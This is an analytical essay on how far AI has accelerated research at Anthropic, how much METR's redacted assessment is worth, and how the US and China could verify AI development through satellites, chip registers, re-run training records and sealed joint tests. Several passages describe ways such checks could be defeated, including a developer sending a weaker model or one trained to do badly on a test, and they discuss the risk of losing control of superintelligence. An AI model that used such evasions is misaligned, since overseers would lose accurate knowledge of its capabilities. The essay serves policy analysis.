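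But such reports are poor evidence of how large the effect is. In METR's experiment of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same programmers now took 18% less time with them, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. It thought the true gain could be much larger because people had kept the tasks where AI helps most out of the experiment, but it still described programmers' own estimates as unreliable. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that all their work went four times as fast, but says that if it did, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

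METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public version in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it to mean 1.3 or 1.5.

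In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic finished training two more models between that date and METR's review.

People changed their minds by very different amounts. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Thezvi barely changed his view, because Anthropic had been publishing similar figures, with at least 1.5 in September and about 1.7 in a later document. METR's agreement was much stronger evidence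 for people who had discounted those figures as marketing than for people who had already believed them.

### What a redacted report is worth

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions about risk unchanged. METR concedes in the full text that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. The full text is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

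A company's power to edit a report weakens favourable findings as evidence more than unfavourable ones. Suppose an evaluator who can publish freely gives a favourable report 90% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so a favourable report moves a reader from 50% confidence that the risk is low to 82%. Now suppose that half of the reports that would have been unfavourable come out favourable, because the company edits them or the evaluator softens them for fear of losing access. A favourable report then appears 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the same reader moves only to 61%.

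The interference halves the probability of an unfavourable report whether or not the risk is low, so such a report is still eight times as likely when the risk is not low, and is equally strong evidence. METR's agreement that the July models were low-risk should therefore count for less than it would from an evaluator whose reports Anthropic could not edit, but its doubts about the early-warning threshold should count for almost as much. METR has published criticism under similar terms before. Its May review found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR (2026) expected at the time that the company would revise the public version.

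The headline finding was less clearly bad news for Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors may like to hear that its research has doubled in speed. The finding also supports Amodei's argument for slowing the industry down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A sceptic could therefore argue that Anthropic was happy to see the finding published, although that argument is harder to make about the correction to the August wording.

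Readers also have to interpret what is missing. If a company had no innocent reason to hide anything, it would remove only worrying evidence, and readers should assume the worst about every gap. Even if it removed reassuring evidence 10% of the time and worrying evidence 90% of the time, worrying evidence would be 9 times as likely to leave a gap. But McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and that the causes were commercially sensitive. If the company therefore removes worrying evidence 95% of the time and reassuring evidence 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2. Readers then learn little from a gap, which also makes it easier for a company to hide worrying evidence.

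Two rules make Anthropic's redactions less of a problem. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended on what it removed, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the stricter rule for the six embedded staff, Anthropic can ask for redactions only in categories agreed beforehand. The number of incidents is not a trade secret about architecture, so readers will have good reason to be suspicious if the staff's report leaves it out. Neither rule lets the public check METR's reasoning. METR changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down as it received more detailed information, and in a few cases the company refused to provide data.

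A second reviewer with full access would help. Thezvi relays writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that it had not. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks. That will add detail, but if it relies on the same internal data, its agreement with METR would not be independent confirmation.

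### Readers in other countries

An evaluator's report can persuade Americans while barely changing a foreign government's view. Suppose an American reader and an official in Beijing each give a 30% probability to the claim that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, and both think METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the claim were true. The American thinks METR would report one 10% of the time if the claim were false, while the official thinks it would do so 60% of the time. If METR reports a doubling, the American's probability rises to 77% and the official's to 36%.

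The official's suspicion would have some basis. METR is an American nonprofit that belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency, and Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. An exaggerated speed-up could make China's position look hopeless or a joint slowdown look urgent, and some people in Beijing already suspect that American talk of restraint is a trap. British and European officials have more reason to trust METR, which works with UK AISI and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office, according to its *Featured Research*.

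More evidence of the same kind would do little to persuade the official in Beijing, who would want to see the data or send someone to look at it. Anthropic removed that data so that other developers could not use it to speed up their own work, and Chinese developers are among those it would least like to help.

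## Checks between the United States and China

An official in Beijing who distrusts American evaluators would be easier to convince with a check that China had helped carry out. The two governments have discussed AI since 2023, but by late November 2026 they had not agreed on any such check.

### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A large American delegation then went to Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side preferred to talk about export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was already restricting China's supply of chips. Beijing said it cared more about applying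 AI than about reaching AGI, but Americans wondered whether this was cover for "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere", according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise, because that would require access to some of the other's most secret systems. The promise is believable mainly because neither side has much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

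The next agreement came almost two years later. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI to begin in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying afterwards that he was "not looking to open it up", because the United States led by at least a year. That lead is longer than any of the estimates based on tests.

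Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that by then they had agreed only in principle to explore the notification system, and that its scope was still unclear. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the vaguer Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

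None of this lets either side check the other's capabilities. A warning through the channel would be informative, because a government is reluctant to admit that its own country's AI has caused a serious incident. But silence would mean little. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report incidents to them. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires this, and that China divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Suppose a government hears about 40% of serious incidents and passes on half of those. A month of silence would then lower the odds that something serious had happened by only 20%.

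The dialogue might do more. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state agency, quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could make later scores more believable, though it would not reveal how either country's models had scored. When METR reported a doubled pace at Anthropic, the sceptical official in Beijing raised the probability of a doubling only from 30% to 36%, because the official thought METR would report one 60% of the time even if there had been none. If knowing METR's methods in detail reduced that 60% to 30%, the official would instead go from 30% to 53% after the same report.

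Testing practices can also reveal things a government would rather keep secret. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains questions that only a specialist would think to ask, and a rival could use a good elicitation method to get more out of its own model. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn of both kinds of leak but still consider shared protocols and research on verification well suited to cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. It could do this because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A general procedure for running a test fairly might be similarly safe to share, unlike the questions in a biological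 weapons test.

### Satellites and power data

Analysts can estimate either country's computing capacity without an agreement between the two. They look for large buildings with heavy cooling equipment and their own electrical substations, estimate how much power each site draws, and work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres partly in this way.

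Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and does 330 trillion operations a second, as in the training of DeepSeek-V3. A site drawing 140 megawatts could then run 100,000 chips, which would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. An analyst could therefore tell whether a rival has enough power for a training run 80 times as large as V3's. The estimate would be less certain for a Chinese site, because the number of operations depends on which chips are inside.

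The 2,048 chips that trained V3 itself would have needed about 3 megawatts, which many ordinary industrial buildings use, so satellites would be a poor way to look for a project of that size. Satellite images also cannot show whether a large site is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, or how good its training methods are. A search of Chinese territory would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that the American rules of November were meant to restrict.

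These observations reveal little that a rival could not already find out, so a government has little reason to object to them. Under an agreement, the two sides could also exchange electricity records for declared sites. If a site reported a steady 20 megawatts but had a substation built for 200, its government would need to explain the difference.

### Chip registers and inspections

Inspectors could instead keep track of the chips. Under a register, each manufacturer would report the chips it makes, each owner would declare where its chips are, and inspectors would visit to count them and read their serial numbers. Inspectors could also demand to see an undeclared site if they suspected it held chips. The register could show whether a country had declared all its chips, and so how large a secret project could be.

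Tracking would be easiest to set up for new chips, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to trace. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions smuggled chips, for which there may be no records, and military data centres that governments may not want to declare. Even a small gap would matter. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, the remaining 1% would still equal 8,800 H100s, more than four times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

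*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for a verified halt, and a register is central to it. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, in which all members would have to follow the same limits on training. They think that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction, and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

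| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. To enforce the limits, the coalition would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power in one place outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed of V3's chips, they would need six years to reach the top limit of 10²⁴ operations.

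But better training methods would weaken this protection. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest rate, after three years the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training. Inspectors could interview the fairly few people able to do such research, but they would have trouble ruling out a classified programme. The restrictions would also be much harder to enforce if AI systems could do the research.

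A register also cannot account for models that already exist. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett reports that the weights of the best open-weight models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model, and did so, could not prove that no copies remained.

Inspectors would also learn where a country keeps its chips, how it powers them and perhaps how it protects them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might expose sensitive information, and their plan would at first require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. They hope mechanisms on the chips can replace some of that access, but Barnett describes these as still prototypes and demonstrations. As a last resort, a country could switch its chips off and let the other side's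 inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would be easy to verify, but the country would lose the use of the chips. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when they proposed it, though they concede that the political will did not exist.

### Training records that an inspector partly re-runs

Counting chips shows how much training a country could do. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips had been used for. Software built into each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, in a form the owner cannot change later. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick some chips at random and ask the developer to show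 which run produced the weights on them. They then use the record to rerun short stretches of the training and check whether they get the same weights.

Repeating a small part is enough to catch a record with many false entries. Suppose a developer divides a record the size of V3's into 10,000 segments and 5% of them are false. If an inspector repeats 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is

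$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%$$

The 60 segments would take about 17,000 chip-hours, or around $33,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. The inspector would have to allow for small differences, because the order in which chips add numbers affects the rounding. A cheat could try to hide changes within that allowance.

This is the only check so far that could test a claim like DeepSeek's about its training cost. If all the chips were registered, it could distinguish a developer that trained a model in 2.8 million chip-hours from one that used five times as many and hid the rest. An accurate record would also show whether the developer had trained on another company's outputs, but only if the inspector could see the data. The check would not directly show how capable the model is.

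The data and settings in the record are much of what a competitor would need to copy the model. An American inspector could pass DeepSeek's methods to American companies, and a Chinese inspector could pass Anthropic's to Chinese companies. The inspector would therefore have to re-run the segments on a machine that could report a mismatch without revealing the record's contents, and both governments would have to trust that machine.

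More recent proposals try to reduce this problem or to rely less on any one device. The chip mechanisms described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would let a developer prove particular facts about a run without handing over the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers monitoring devices attached to the chips and protected channels for whistleblowers, so that one failure would not defeat the whole system. Barnett cites other work from 2025 on confirming that chips are running only approved models. Such checks would matter if a dangerous model already existed, because using it would require no new training. None of these systems has yet faced a government determined to defeat it.

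### Joint tests in sealed computers

A government has to test a foreign model to learn how capable it is. American testers can already test Chinese models such as GLM-5.3, because the developers publish the weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with Claude Mythos 5 or with a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff. A joint test would therefore give Beijing more new information than Washington, unless it included unreleased Chinese models.

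The test could run on a computer that neither side can see inside. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can encrypt the data they are working on and sign a statement of which program they are running. The two governments would first agree on a test program and inspect it line by line. The signed statement would let both confirm that the computer was running only that program. The developer would then send in the model's weights and the testers would send in their questions, both encrypted. The program would put the questions to the model, mark the answers, release only the score and erase everything else. The developer would not learn the questions, so it could not train on them, and the testers would not get the weights.

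Chinese testers could put their own secret questions to an American model and see whether the eight-month lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek was still there. This could settle part of the argument about the estimate. The result would serve the same purpose as the Joint Verification Experiment did for Soviet nuclear test yields.

But the developer chooses which model to send. A high score would still be convincing, but a low one may mean only that the developer sent a weaker model or trained it to do badly. A sealed test could help Beijing prove that it had caught up, but not that it had fallen behind or held back. Shavit's scheme could reduce this problem by letting an inspector compare a hash of the tested weights with the records of the largest training run. The testers and the developer would also have to agree on a harness, and a harness designed for one company's model might make another's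 look weak.

It also matters who makes the sealed computer. China would have good reason to doubt that an American chip would keep information secret, and American companies would not send their weights to a Chinese one. Barnett notes that attackers can sometimes extract weights by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, and that a developer would find this easier than an outsider because it has the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues add that a partner could plant a back door in jointly built equipment.

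The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem in aerial photography. A country about to be photographed could inspect the other side's aircraft to confirm it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply the aircraft itself. Two governments might likewise buy many identical computers, choose some at random to take apart, and use the others for the test. This would make planting a hidden fault riskier, though modern chips are much harder to inspect than cameras.

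The basic technology is already on sale, but the two governments' 2026 announcements did not mention a joint test. The two sides could start by exchanging testing practices, because they would need to agree on a procedure before they could write the program.

### Why a convincing check can be dangerous

Governments rarely accept intrusive checks, even when an agreement would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this mainly to what they call the trade-off between transparency and security: a check that reveals cheating may also reveal how to win a war against the country that allowed it. They argue that fear of cheating cannot explain this reluctance by itself, because a country could remove that fear by letting the other side look.

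In one model of arms control, country B might arm in secret and country A might monitor it. An agreement can hold only if A is likely enough to catch B cheating that B prefers to comply, and if A doesn't learn so much from monitoring that it prefers to break the agreement and attack.

Suppose B would gain 30 by arming undetected and lose 20 if A caught it. With a probability $\tau$ of detection, B complies if

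$$20\tau \ge 30(1-\tau)$$

so A must have at least a 60% chance of catching it. Now suppose that without any inspections, A would be better off by 10 keeping the agreement than attacking. If every 10 percentage points of detection also gives A military information worth 2, A will prefer to attack once detection is above 50%. No level of monitoring then satisfies both conditions. If the same monitoring gave away only half as much, any level from 60% upwards would work.

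Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because he expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. He also wanted to keep Iran guessing, and either motive would make his obstruction weak evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

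The checks proposed for AI mostly fit this pattern. Satellite images expose few secrets, but they miss a lot. Training records would be far more convincing, but they would reveal methods that could help the other side catch up. An inspector who visits a data centre learns where it is vulnerable, which matters more if the inspector's government is considering a strike to stop a project it fears. Sealed computers are meant to avoid this trade-off by releasing one fact and hiding the rest. If they worked as intended, each side could learn what it needed to know without learning much that would help it in a war.

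The trade-off may not be the only factor in whether rivals reach agreement. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to seek one. Countries that used to rely on informal understandings then make lightly monitored agreements, while countries that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensively monitored ones.

### Can an AI project escape the trade-off?

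In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study technologies with both civilian and military uses. In their theory, inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more secrets when the technology is found throughout a country's economy and armed forces. A technology with both features is very hard to control by agreement.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that AI in general has both features but argue that a project to build superintelligence would have neither. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, so monitoring them would expose no new secrets. Its owner could keep it separate from the computers that run military AI. Because nobody would have superintelligence yet, no economy would depend on it.

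They also think the check would not have to be very good. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but that a race could cause a war, a loss of control over the system or the end of democracy at home. If so, each side would prefer that neither built it. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a government gives probability $p$ that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth $10p$ to it and racing is worth $2p + (1-p)$, so it should hold back if

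$$10p > 1 + p$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 11%. Even a rough check might make a government that confident.

The conclusion depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, a government would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the government would race however good the check was. Someone who expects to control superintelligence safely and dominate the world with it would value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman do not take a position on how likely a loss of control is.

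Another of their examples shows how a check could change the decision of even a government that cares only about its own survival. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If a check reduced the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, even though it still put its own risk of losing control at 10%.

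Barnett and Scher and colleagues also want an agreement, but theirs would need much more demanding checks. They worry that a developer could spread one training run across many small sites, or use better methods to train a dangerous model without a huge data centre. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that either development would make a project harder to distinguish from civilian AI. Barnett adds that a model that can do AI research could make rapid progress without any large training run. From outside, a data centre doing that work would look much like one serving customers.

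The events of 2026 support the more pessimistic view. The companies closest to automating AI research also sell their models to the public, and the same models write customers' software and help develop the next generation. The leading companies therefore don't run AI development as a visible project separate from the rest of the economy. The trade-off is probably still milder for a few very large training runs than for AI in general, and an agreement limited to those runs would leak less sensitive information. But it would leave many other ways for capabilities to grow.

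### Whether knowing the truth helps

Even a perfect check might make the world more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of rivals racing to build a powerful AI. Each side has some research capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety, which slows it down. The side with the most capability left after this always wins and uses its AI. The less the winner devoted to safety, the more likely a disaster that harms everyone.

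Suppose two sides, A and B, each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Spending 1 on safety removes the risk, spending 0.9 leaves a 10% risk, and so on. Each side considers losing as bad as a disaster. The table gives the risk of disaster under three states of knowledge.

| What each side knows | A has 1.8, B has 1.6 | A has 1.8, B has 0.4 | Average over all possible pairs |
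|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 0% | 42% |

If each side knows only its own capability, each does best by spending half of that capability on safety. B's remaining performance is then equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If A has a capability of 1.8 and spends $s$, between 0.8 and 1, it wins with probability $1.8 - s$ and avoids a disaster with probability $s$. The product $s(1.8 - s)$ is largest when $s$ is 0.9, half of A's capability.

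When both capabilities are public, B knows that it is slightly behind and gives up no capability for safety, since losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. A can then give up only its lead of 0.2 without losing the race. If B's capability is only 0.4, B still neglects safety, but A can take full precautions and win. Public knowledge therefore makes a very unequal race safer and a close one far more dangerous. On average, the added danger outweighs the benefit in this example.

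Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object that the better performer does not always win, because research involves luck. In their model, a side with performance $k_i$ beats a rival with performance $k_j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

The number $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. If $m$ is zero, each side wins half the time whatever it does. As $m$ grows, the result approaches that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the leader is certain to win.

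When two sides know they are equally capable and still consider losing as bad as a disaster, each can become more likely to win by cutting its own safety a little, but this also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. These effects balance when each side spends $2/m$ on safety, or the full amount if $m$ is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness ($m$) | Chance that a side 0.2 ahead wins | Risk of disaster between equal rivals |
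|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% |

If luck matters enough, two sides that discover they are equally capable have little to gain by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that making capabilities public is safer than leaving each side to know only its own, except when small leads are highly decisive.

Accurate information about a rival can help, because a country that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. For example, the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

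A large gap may not always reduce the risk, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same research as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when the rivals are bitter enemies.

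Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a further step along a familiar path, and much recent progress in AI has come from training similar models with more computing power. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If small leads are decisive, a close race like this is the dangerous case. An American president who had thought the lead was more than a year, and then learned it was four months, might press companies to spend less time on safety.

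But the rivals in these models can respond to what they learn only by spending more or less on safety, not by making a deal with each other. In the bargaining models, a deal is easier to find when the two sides agree more closely about their relative strength. A president who learned that the lead was only four months might also see more reason to accept limits on both sides. The effect of the news would then depend partly on whether the governments already had a proposal for such limits that included a way to check them.
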